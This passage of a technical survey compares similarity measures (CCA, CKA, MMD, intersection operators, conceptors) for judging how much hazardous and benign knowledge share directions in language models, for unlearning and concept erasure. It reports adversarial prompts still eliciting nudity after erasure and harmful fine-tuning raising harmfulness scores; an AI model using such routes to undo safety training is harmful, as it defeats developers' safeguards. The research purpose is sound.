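where $h_i$ is the list of values along the $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. Directions that account for more of the original activations therefore count for more. This does little about a shortage of pairs, because a weighted average of correlations that nearly all equal 1 will usually be close to 1 as well. The weights also come from only one of the two sets, so exchanging benign and hazardous can change the score.

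A third remedy, the canonical ridge, replaces the length $\|Xw\|$ in the correlation formula with $\sqrt{\|Xw\|^2 + \kappa\|w\|^2}$ and makes the same change on the other side. The penalty falls mainly on directions with little variance, which need a long $w$ to produce sizeable values. Kornblith and colleagues are unenthusiastic because the results shrink towards zero and stop being correlations as $\kappa$ grows. A well-chosen $\kappa$ improves predictions on new data, but it makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

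The most direct check is to fit the canonical directions on some of the pairs and calculate the correlations on the rest. Correlations that came only from having too few pairs will mostly disappear. The number of dimensions still has to be reduced first, because directions fitted to so little data would otherwise be mostly noise, and a real relationship could disappear too. ConceptGuard's pairs cover only 68 concepts, so a fair test would hold out whole concepts. Otherwise, the correlations on the held-out pairs could be high because the same concepts appeared in the pairs used for fitting.

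Repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that each benign query is matched with a random hazardous one, gives the range of correlations that chance produces for these activations. A stricter version shuffles only within a concept, so that phishing queries are still paired with phishing queries. The correlation that remains after this second shuffle comes from the shared concept, and only the amount by which the original correlation exceeds it reflects the match between individual queries.

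### Centred kernel alignment

The best-known criticism of CCA is about more than sample size. Raghu and colleagues liked the fact that invertible linear transformations do not affect it, since the next layer of a network can undo any such transformation. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives these no more weight than directions with hardly any variance. Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

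$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

for centred $X$ and $Y$. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ are inner products between examples, so this matrix records which examples the model treats as similar. CKA measures how well $XX^{\top}$ matches $YY^{\top}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that it amounts to CCA with each comparison between two directions weighted by the variance along both.

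"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the various forms of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%.

CCA did better in the same test on transformers, a result that gets much less attention. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models and compared their layers over 75,804 tokens. CCA's average squared correlation identified the right layer 88 to 95% of the time, and linear CKA 74 to 96%, depending on where in the layer they took the activations. Language models are transformers too, so CCA's poor results on image networks are not much of a reason to avoid it for language models, provided there are enough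 examples.

CKA doesn't fully solve the small-sample problem either. For unrelated random activations with equal variance in every direction, its value is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.5 for 2,583 pairs and 2,560 dimensions. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but a raw CKA score still needs a baseline. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is a later paper about this bias. CKA also has the same limitation as CCA for finding shared directions. Rotating activations does not change the inner products between them, so CKA is exactly 1 when the hazardous activations are rotated copies of the benign ones.

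Unlearning researchers use CKA to compare two models on the same inputs. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class of pictures from image classifiers and compared them with classifiers retrained without that class. On the forgotten pictures, the retrained classifiers had an average CKA of 0.80 with one another. A removal method called SCRUB brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, as retraining did, but the classifiers it produced had a CKA of only 0.52 with the retrained ones. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection and found that most methods left the network highly similar to the original. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports CKA values close to 1 between language models before and after a single round of unlearning.

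No published study appears to have applied CCA to hazardous and benign knowledge in a language model. The closest seems to be the work of Yong and colleagues, who also ran SVCCA to check their CKA results.

### Distances between point clouds

Measures that treat the two sets of texts as clouds of points don't require pairing texts across the sets, so the sets can differ in size. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use three such measures to check whether their training method separates biology from other knowledge. They average each text's final-layer activations over its tokens and scale the result to length 1, so every text becomes a point on a sphere.

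The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, define it as

$$E = \frac{v_r + v_f}{\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the means of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the points. The variances $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the average squared distances of each set's points from that set's mean. A low score indicates disentanglement. If both sets have a variance of 1 and the same number of points, the score is $4/D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the means, so it is 1 when the means are 2 apart and 25 when they are 0.4 apart.

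The score has no upper limit, and its absolute size is hard to interpret. Tang and Khanna's values for models after unlearning range from about 0.02, where the text to forget came from books, to 92, where it came from news. The score also depends on the relative size of the sets, because $\mu$ lies closer to the mean of the larger one. If the forget set holds a tenth of all the points instead of half, the score is 39% lower, even if neither cloud changes. Comparisons are safest between models tested on the same texts, so Wybitul and colleagues report only changes relative to their normally trained model.

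The score depends on the distance between the means but not on the directions in which the clouds vary. If two clouds have the same mean, the score is infinite, whether they occupy the same subspace or orthogonal ones. It also sums the spread over all directions, so variation unrelated to the difference between the sets makes them look more entangled.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clouds through a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that is large when two points are close:

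$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random points from one cloud, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The value is positive when points tend to lie closer to their own cloud than to the other one. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so MMD can detect differences in shape that the variance entanglement score misses. The width $\sigma$ sets the scale of the differences MMD detects, and Wybitul and colleagues sum five Gaussians with widths from 0.41 to 1.64. But MMD depends only on distances between points, so a given value could come from a shift along one direction or from small differences along hundreds.

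The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. It is easy to compute on a line, where the best plan is to sort both sets and match them in order, but hard to estimate reliably in high dimensions. The sliced version projects both clouds onto random lines (Wybitul and colleagues use 512) and averages the squared distances between the projections. The average doesn't show which directions the clouds differ in. It also dilutes any difference confined to a few directions, because a random line is nearly at right angles to all of them. If two identical clouds in a $d$-dimensional space are shifted apart by a distance $\delta$, the average squared distance is only about $\delta^2/d$.

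In practice, both MMD and the sliced distance respond much more to a difference in means than to a difference in subspaces. For example, if two Gaussian clouds have the same mean, each has a total variance of 1 spread evenly over its own 50 dimensions, and the two sets of dimensions are orthogonal, then their principal angles are all 90 degrees. Yet with a kernel width of 1 for MMD, each measure gives roughly the value it would give for two such clouds in the same 50 dimensions with means only 0.14 apart. This is because, in so many dimensions, two random points from one cloud are about as far from each other as they are from a point in the other cloud.

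The table below compares all the measures on three constructed cases, assuming plenty of data, a benign mean at the origin, and principal angles calculated after centring each set on its own mean.

| Hazardous activations | Principal angles | Canonical correlations | CKA | Variance entanglement score | MMD, sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign ones rotated into unused directions | 90° | 1 | 1 | infinite | small |
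| Same distribution as the benign ones, pairs unrelated | 0° | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Benign ones plus a large constant shift | 0° | 1 | 1 | near 0 | large |

Principal angles miss differences in means, which the point-cloud measures detect well, so it may be worth reporting both. But the two kinds of measure are easy to confuse. Tang and Khanna define what a model should forget as the subspace spanned by its forget-set activations, but they measure entanglement with the variance score, MMD and the Wasserstein distance. Their method pushes forget-set activations away from those of the retain set. If it simply moved the whole forget cloud along one new direction, entanglement would fall on all three measures, even though the two sets still shared every direction they had shared before.

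## Operators that isolate shared directions

Erasing dangerous knowledge while keeping benign knowledge requires knowing which directions the two share, but an overlap score measures only how much they share. An intersection operator is a matrix that isolates the shared directions. An exact formula for it dates from 1969, and Instant Concept Erasure, a recent method for removing concepts from image generators, uses it. But the formula counts a direction as shared only if both subspaces contain it exactly, which rarely happens when the subspaces are estimated from data. Softer operators give partial weight to directions that nearly coincide.

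### The parallel sum

Two resistors with resistances $a$ and $b$, wired in parallel, act like one resistor with resistance $a(a+b)^{-1}b$. In 1969, W. N. Anderson and R. J. Duffin carried this rule over to symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and called the result the parallel sum:

$$A:B = A(A+B)^{\dagger}B .$$

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it can be inverted and sends all others to zero. The matrix $A:B$ contains a direction only if both $A$ and $B$ do, just as the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel is zero if either resistance is zero.

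A projector onto a subspace is a matrix that leaves vectors inside the subspace unchanged and sends vectors at right angles to it to zero. If $P$ and $Q$ are the projectors onto two subspaces, the projector onto their intersection is

$$\Pi = 2P(P+Q)^{\dagger}Q .$$

Anderson and Schreiber, in *The infimum of two projections*, extended this formula to infinitely many dimensions, and the proof is short. Write $T = P+Q$. If $Tx=0$, then $x^{\top}Tx = \|Px\|^2+\|Qx\|^2 = 0$, so $x$ is at right angles to both subspaces. The range of $T$ (the set of all its outputs) therefore contains both subspaces, which means that $TT^{\dagger}P = P$ and $QT^{\dagger}T = Q$. Substituting $P = T-Q$ and $Q = T-P$ gives

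$$PT^{\dagger}Q = (T-Q)\,T^{\dagger}(T-P) = T - P - Q + QT^{\dagger}P = QT^{\dagger}P .$$

The left side applies $P$ last and the right side applies $Q$ last, so every output lies in the intersection of the two subspaces. The equation also shows that the matrix is symmetric, so it sends everything orthogonal to the intersection to zero. If $x$ lies in both subspaces, then $Tx = 2x$ and $T^{\dagger}x = x/2$, so $2PT^{\dagger}Qx = x$. Without the factor of 2, the result would be $x/2$, just as two equal resistors in parallel have half the resistance of one.

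For the two planes used earlier to illustrate principal angles, the formula gives the matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix keeps $e_1$, the direction the planes share, and discards everything else.

### Instant Concept Erasure

*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) uses the formula to remove artistic styles, objects, people and explicit content from models that generate images or video from text. In these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings, and a few weight matrices pass these to the part that generates the image or video. The paper's method, Instant Concept Erasure (ICE), changes only those matrices. It needs no training and takes about two seconds on an image model.

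To erase Van Gogh's style, ICE first collects embeddings of a few prompts such as "painting by Van Gogh" and finds their main directions, with a singular value $\sigma_i$ for each. It does not treat all of these directions alike. Each one gets the weight

$$\lambda_i = \frac{2\sigma_i}{\sigma_i+\sigma_{\max}},$$

which is 1 for the strongest direction, 0.67 for one half as strong and 0.18 for one a tenth as strong. Summing the weighted directions gives an erase operator $P_e$, and the same steps on a preserve set give $P_p$. The overlap operator is $\Pi = 2P_e(P_e+P_p)^{\dagger}P_p$. For an embedding $x$, written as a row, ICE looks for the part $x_{\text{ice}}$ to remove by minimising

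$$\|x_{\text{ice}} - xP_e\|^2 + \|x_{\text{ice}}\Pi\|^2 .$$

The first term asks for everything in the erase subspace, and the second penalises any part of it that lies in the overlap. Setting the gradient to zero gives $x_{\text{ice}} = xP_{\text{ice}}$, with

$$P_{\text{ice}} = P_e\,(I+\Pi\Pi^{\top})^{-1}.$$

ICE then multiplies the weight matrices by $I - P_{\text{ice}}$ once, so the edit is permanent and does not slow the model down.

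When $P_e$ and $P_p$ are exact projectors, the formula simplifies to $P_{\text{ice}} = P_e - \tfrac12\Pi$. The edit completely removes every direction unique to Van Gogh and removes half of each direction that Van Gogh shares with the preserve set. In their supplement, Das Biswas and colleagues describe the operator as $P_e - \Pi$, which would leave the shared directions alone, but their objective yields this operator only if the second term has a very large weight. If the intersection is empty, then $\Pi = 0$ and ICE reduces to plain removal of the erase subspace, the approach it was meant to improve on.

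The preserve set is an empty prompt, because listing everything a model should keep is impossible. Image generators already run the empty prompt alongside the user's prompt at every step, to represent what the model would draw without instructions. Das Biswas and colleagues argue that its embedding captures generic features such as "painting" or "art". The empty prompt may be a fair stand-in for general image quality, but it would be a poor one for adjacent knowledge. For example, someone removing the weaponisation of viruses from a language model wants to protect ordinary virology, and an empty prompt has no particular connection with that subject.

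Results are good on tests that compare models before and after the edit. In the table below, a classifier judged whether the generated pictures or video frames showed the right object, and GPT-4o judged which of five artists had most likely made a painting.

| Recognised correctly (%) | Erased concept, before → after | Other concepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (images) | 78.2 → 1.3 | 78.2 → 80.3 |
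| Van Gogh's style, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95 → 27 | 95 → 96 |
| Ten objects, CogVideoX-2B (video) | 78.4 → 6.9 | 78.4 → 75.4 |

GPT-4o had five artists to choose from, so 27% is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. On the video model, the competing method T2VUnlearning erased objects about as well but cut recognition of the other objects to 54.0%.

However, the objects, such as chain saws, churches and golf balls, have little in common to begin with. CURE, an earlier method from the same researchers that has no overlap step, also reached 1.3% on the erased objects and kept 79.6% on the others. Faces are a harder case because they resemble one another. Das Biswas and colleagues show sample pictures in which the model no longer reproduces Emma Stone's face but still reproduces Emma Roberts's. They also report face-similarity scores averaging 0.88 for the identities Stable Diffusion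 1.5 was supposed to keep, but give no score for the unedited model, so it is hard to know how much the edit lowered them.

Erasing unsafe content worked less completely. After nudity was removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 1.1% of the time, down from 83.1%, but another attack still succeeded 26.6% of the time, down from 69.7%. For ordinary captions, a standard score for how well pictures match their text barely changed, from 31.3 to 31.2. On the larger video model, CogVideoX-5B, the share of harmful prompts that produced unsafe video fell from 79.6% to 39.3%, and two quality scores for ordinary videos dropped by three to four points.

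The overlap operator seems to contribute. When Das Biswas and colleagues left it out, recognition of the other objects fell from 80.3% to 69.5%, with no change on the erased ones. Leaving out the weights $\lambda_i$ lowered it more, to 61.4%. Replacing the overlap operator with the simple product $P_eP_p$ gave 75.1%, so about half of the operator's benefit doesn't depend on the intersection formula.

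### Directions that almost coincide

The operator $2P(P+Q)^{\dagger}Q$ projects onto the intersection of two subspaces, where $P$ and $Q$ are the orthogonal projectors onto each one. Two lines through the origin that are 10 degrees apart meet only at a single point, so the operator is zero, even though their overlap score is 0.97 and most people measuring overlap would call them nearly the same direction. The operator is still zero when the lines are a thousandth of a degree apart, and it jumps to the full projector onto the shared line at 0 degrees.

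Because of this jump, estimated subspaces nearly always intersect only at the origin. Two 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space need not share any direction. Even if the true hazardous and benign subspaces do share one, a different sample of text will tilt each estimate slightly, and the shared direction will disappear from the intersection. The exception is when the two dimensions add up to more than $d$, as with the GPT-2 subspaces mentioned earlier, but then any two subjects would share directions.

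The weights in ICE do not solve this problem. Das Biswas and colleagues note that their proof covers exact projectors while their implementation uses weighted operators, and they argue that this is harmless because the weights are all positive and so preserve the span of each concept. That is true, but it also means that the weights leave the intersection of the spans unchanged. Anderson and Schreiber show that the range of $A:B$ is exactly the intersection of the ranges of $A$ and $B$, for any matrices for which the parallel sum is defined. Positive weights change neither range, so the weighted formula also gives zero if the subspaces meet only at the origin.

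Removing the overlap operator may have hurt for reasons that have little to do with meaning. One possible reason is the marker that opens every prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder reads from left to right, so this marker has the same embedding whatever comes after it. If ICE includes this embedding in both sets, the sets share one direction exactly, and every prompt uses it. Protecting even half of that direction could help with all the other objects.

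The other explanation is rounding. Software that computes a pseudo-inverse treats eigenvalues below a cut-off as zero. For two lines 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalues of $P+Q$ are $1 \pm \cos 10°$, or 1.985 and 0.015. With a cut-off of 0.01, the software keeps both eigenvalues and the formula gives zero. With a cut-off of 0.02, it discards the smaller one and the formula returns a matrix of full strength, as if the lines coincided. The measured intersection can therefore depend on a setting that few people would think to report.

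Before the closed formula, the standard way to find the intersection was to project back and forth between the subspaces indefinitely. For lines 10 degrees apart, each round trip multiplies a vector by $\cos^2 10° = 0.97$, so 5% of it is left after 100 rounds. Stopping early keeps more of a direction the closer it is to being shared. The product $P_eP_p$ in the ICE experiment stops after a single pass, which may be why it recovered so much of the benefit.

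### Graded intersections from covariances

The parallel sum behaves much better on covariance matrices that have some variance in every direction. For invertible matrices it can be written as

$$A:B = (A^{-1}+B^{-1})^{-1}.$$

Suppose that each of two sets of activations in a plane has variance 1 along its own main line and a small variance $\varepsilon$ at right angles to it, and let the main lines be an angle $\theta$ apart. Then $A^{-1} = \tfrac1\varepsilon I - (\tfrac1\varepsilon - 1)\,pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the unit vector along the first line, and $B^{-1}$ has the same form. Adding the two and inverting shows that twice the largest eigenvalue of $A:B$ is

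$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{2-(1-\varepsilon)(1+\cos\theta)} .$$

| Angle between the lines | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\varepsilon = 0$ (exact projectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lines 10 degrees apart count as a bit more than half shared. The value falls to one half at an angle of roughly $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ radians, which is about 11 degrees for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 1 degree for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The background variance therefore sets how far apart two lines can be and still count as mostly shared. This makes some sense, because activations that spread widely around their main line do not determine that line very precisely. But two models with identical angles could get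 different values because one has noisier activations. The operator also returns the line halfway between the two, so when they are 10 degrees apart, the returned line is 5 degrees from each.

### Conceptors

Herbert Jaeger devised a family of operators that works this way, called conceptors, to control recurrent neural networks. A conceptor is a soft projector. Given the second-moment matrix $R$ of a set of activations, it is

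$$C = R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

so a direction with variance $\sigma$ keeps a fraction $\sigma/(\sigma+\alpha^{-2})$ of its length instead of all or nothing. The number $\alpha$, the aperture, controls how generous the conceptor is. Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors. NOT is $I - C$, and AND is

$$C_1\wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1}+C_2^{-1}-I)^{-1}.$$

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) explains that the AND of two conceptors is the conceptor computed from $(R_1^{-1}+R_2^{-1})^{-1}$, the parallel sum of the two second-moment matrices. The aperture is therefore a second setting, in addition to $\varepsilon$. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an aperture of 1 gives AND a largest eigenvalue of 0.33 when the lines are 0 degrees apart, 0.22 at 10 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees. With an aperture of 10, the values are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.50,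 so even perpendicular lines look half shared.

Postmus and Abreu used conceptors for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. They tested simple word tasks on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To make the model give the French antonym of a word, they computed one conceptor for translation into French and one for antonyms, then applied the AND of the two. On all three combined tasks they tested, this worked better than the usual approach of averaging two steering vectors. On French antonyms, it also did better than a steering vector computed from examples of the combined task. They did not measure how much the subspaces for the separate tasks overlapped, so their results don't show whether AND needs overlap to work.

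*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) computed conceptors from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences per concept and chose two pairs of concepts with different overlap. Politics and sentiment had an overlap score of about 0.19 over their ten strongest directions, while views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights had about 0.50. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the model the paper steered, the scores were closer, at 0.28 and 0.53. The paper did not centre the activations, so a shared mean direction could account for 0.1 of each score.

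For each pair, they wrote 300 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched both concepts, one matched only the first, one matched only the second, and one was neutral. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the option each operation was supposed to favour.

| Operation | Favoured option | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
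| Sentiment alone | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion alone | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND is more meaningful when concepts overlap, whereas AND-NOT also works when they barely overlap. The claim about AND-NOT is better supported. AND raised the probability of "both" by about the same amount at low overlap (0.06) as at high overlap (0.05), although at low overlap the model did not pick that option more often.

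AND-NOT is the more relevant operation for removing one kind of knowledge while keeping its neighbour. At low overlap, most of its gain came from the neutral option, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while the option about politics alone changed little. At high overlap, it suppressed the neighbouring concept, whose option fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose using AND-NOT to suppress a harmful concept while preserving a useful capability, but they have not tried it. Their evidence so far comes from two pairs of concepts in one small model, and they chose the best settings separately for each operation.

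Both studies also had far fewer activations than dimensions. Postmus and Abreu had 100 per task in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had 200 per concept in 2,304. Matrices built from so few activations have no variance in most directions, so the inverses in the formula for AND do not exist. With pseudo-inverses, the parallel sum reduces to the exact intersection, which is normally empty. An implementation can avoid this by adding a small constant to every variance, but that constant acts as $\varepsilon$ and determines how close two directions must be to count as shared. Anyone using AND to isolate what dangerous and benign knowledge share should report the constant.

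### Stripping out what related tasks share

A different approach is to avoid the intersection altogether and subtract from the target whatever lies along the benign directions. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, do this with weights instead of activations. For each task, they train low-rank matrices (rank 16 in their experiments) that stand for the task in each layer's weights. If $v$ is a direction of the task to be removed and $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are perpendicular unit directions of a related task, they replace $v$ by

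$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{N} (v\cdot u_j)\,u_j .$$

They call this step subspace discrimination. They then rebuild the task's matrix from the new directions and subtract it from the model's weights.

The step removes a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the squared length of $v$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. This share falls smoothly from 100% at 0 degrees to 97% at 10, 75% at 30 and zero at 90. The step errs in the opposite direction from the exact intersection. For two lines 10 degrees apart, ICE with exact projectors would erase the target completely and protect nothing, whereas subspace discrimination would leave a remnant 0.17 times as long as the original, at right angles to the benign line.

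Lizzo and Heck tested it on Llama 2 70B with pairs of related tasks. The tasks included school-level maths word problems (GSM8K), questions about books and films (NarrativeQA), and questions taken from web searches (NaturalQuestions).

| Task removed | Shared part stripped out first? | Removed task, before → after | Related task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | 0.483 → 0.017 | Arithmetic: 0.991 → 0.633 |
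| GSM8K | Yes | 0.483 → 0.087 | Arithmetic: 0.991 → 0.956 |
| Arithmetic | No | 0.991 → 0.028 | GSM8K: 0.483 → 0.087 |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 0.991 → 0.825 | GSM8K: 0.483 → 0.461 |
| NarrativeQA | No | 0.778 → 0.118 | NaturalQuestions: 0.680 → 0.263 |
| NarrativeQA | Yes | 0.778 → 0.135 | NaturalQuestions: 0.680 → 0.628 |

When the target was GSM8K or NarrativeQA, excluding the shared directions from the removal preserved most of the performance on the related task and barely weakened the removal. When the target was arithmetic, it preserved the related task but mostly prevented the removal. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the arithmetic subspace lies inside the GSM8K subspace, since word problems require arithmetic and much else. Excluding the shared directions would then leave many GSM8K directions to remove but almost no arithmetic ones. An overlap score that divides by the smaller subspace's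 dimension would be close to 1 whichever task was the target, so it could not have predicted this difference. If dangerous biology relates to benign biology as arithmetic relates to word problems, this method would protect the benign knowledge by leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

In UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck train the task matrices in a network whose original weights they have replaced with random ones, and then subtract the result from the original model. There is no obvious reason why a network trained from a random start would use the same coordinates as the pretrained one, so it isn't clear why the subtraction removes the right knowledge. The results suggest that it does, but the explanation in terms of shared subspaces is less certain than the results themselves.

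A later experiment on languages gives it some support. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, taught models facts about invented authors in several languages and found that the weight subspaces for different languages overlapped substantially. They used subspace discrimination to split each subspace into a part common to all the languages and a remainder specific to one. Removing the common part made the models forget the facts in every language, while removing a language-specific remainder mainly affected that language.

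The ordinary version of the method, applied in one language at a time, was less thorough. A fact set counted as forgotten if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned it ($p > 0.1$). After Llama 3 unlearned the facts in English, it passed this test in English ($p = 0.26$), Spanish and Italian but failed in Hindi script ($p = 0.04$). After it unlearned them in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but failed in English ($p = 0.002$).

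## What has been measured in trained models

Few studies directly compare dangerous science with benign science. More compare harmful behaviour, such as abuse or help with crime, with useful behaviour, such as solving maths problems. The two kinds of text or training nearly always overlap well above chance in studies that report a chance level or allow one to be calculated. Several studies also find directions or features that respond mainly to one kind of text, but these often reflect the text's topic or tone more than any danger.

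### Harmful and useful training updates

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety training changes a model's weights along its own directions. If it did, a developer could protect a model during later training by blocking changes along those directions. They used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the raw model's weights from those of the aligned version, which its developer had trained to be helpful and harmless. They took the leading singular directions of this difference as a candidate "safety subspace". For some models, they also trained the raw model on harmless answers themselves and built a second candidate in the same way.

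They then trained the aligned models further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers from a dataset called BeaverTails. From each resulting change in the weights, called an update, they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate the model's responses to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

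The useful and harmful updates both had about as much of their squared size in the candidate subspace as in a random subspace of the same dimension, but the candidate directions had more influence on behaviour. The table shows the effect of keeping a quarter of the candidate directions, either the leading ones or a random selection.

| Model | Maths accuracy, aligned → full update | Leading / random quarter | Harmfulness, aligned → full update | Leading / random quarter |
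|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful training equally, and so represent general learning rather than safety. This conclusion fits the two smallest models better than the other three. On Llama 2 7B, the leading quarter of directions produced 36% of the harmful update's full effect, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For the useful update, the shares were 40% and 30%. The useful-update shares are imprecise because the accuracies have only two decimals, but in the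 larger models the leading directions seem to matter somewhat more for harmfulness than for usefulness.

Their next experiment was closer to a real defence. They trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the candidate directions from the update. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so the targeted filter was worse than a random one. Keeping only the candidate directions did not separate accuracy from harmfulness either. On Llama 2 7B, keeping the leading half of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.25 and a harmfulness of 2.15, the same as keeping half the directions of a random matrix.

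Because the candidate subspace might have been the wrong one, the paper also compared the updates with one another. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the harmful update did with the alignment update it partly undoes. Similar training procedures could explain this whatever the content, since the useful and harmful updates came from short training runs with the same settings and starting point, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. The results did hold up in several checks, including a different method of safety training on Llama 3.2 1B and projections confined to single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

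### Harmful and useful prompts

In the same study, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations from useful and harmful prompts. The useful prompts were competition maths problems, and the harmful ones came from BeaverTails and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements for research on hate speech. Averaged over the later layers, the useful and harmful subspaces overlapped above chance. In some models the overlap was already strong among the few highest-variance directions, while in others it was substantial only at higher energy thresholds. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, as would be expected if all harmful prompts shared a common subspace. Replacing the maths problems with harmless prompts designed to test for refusals gave similar results on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

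*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) seems to contradict this. It trained a linear classifier for each of many kinds of harmfulness and compared the classifiers' directions. In every layer but the second-to-last, the directions were nearly the same, with a single direction accounting for at least 95% of the classifiers' total squared length.

Both results can be true because two sets of prompts can be separated along a direction in which neither set varies much. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured an average angle of 64.8 degrees between the highest-variance directions of benign and harmful prompts in 12 models, with a range of 39 to 78 degrees. The direction that best separated the two sets was 81.7 degrees from the highest-variance benign direction, so only about 2% of its squared length lay along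 the benign direction.

These studies concern harmful behaviour, and their results apply only partly to hazardous knowledge. If maths problems and hate speech share many directions, dangerous and benign virology should share those and others related to their common subject, so high overlap between them would be unsurprising. The experiments on weights apply less well, because post-training changes refusal directions much more than the places where a model stores facts. Failing to find a safety subspace is therefore weak evidence about whether facts about weaponisation have their own directions.

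### How the number of directions changes the result

Mohanty and colleagues report a subspace affinity between 0.27 and 0.55 for their toxic and safe comments at every number of directions up to 50, with a dip at around 8 to 10. With 50 directions, the angles they list give an average squared cosine of at least 0.39, which is compatible with that range. The other common definition of affinity, the square root of that average, would be at least 0.62, above their reported range. Their affinity is therefore the average squared cosine, which is on the same scale as the overlap score.

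The paper calls the two subspaces distinct because their affinity never reached 0.85, its threshold for a shared span. But the affinity was always far above chance, which is at most 0.012 for up to 50 directions.

The median principal angle between the subspaces falls from 58 degrees with two directions to 37 with 50. Chance explains little of this, since the angle for random subspaces would fall only from about 89 to 85 degrees. But adding directions can shrink the angles in another way. Suppose two texts vary within the same plane, one mostly along the horizontal axis and the other mostly along the vertical. The angle between their subspaces is 90 degrees if each has one direction, but both angles are 0 if each has two, even though the texts haven't changed.

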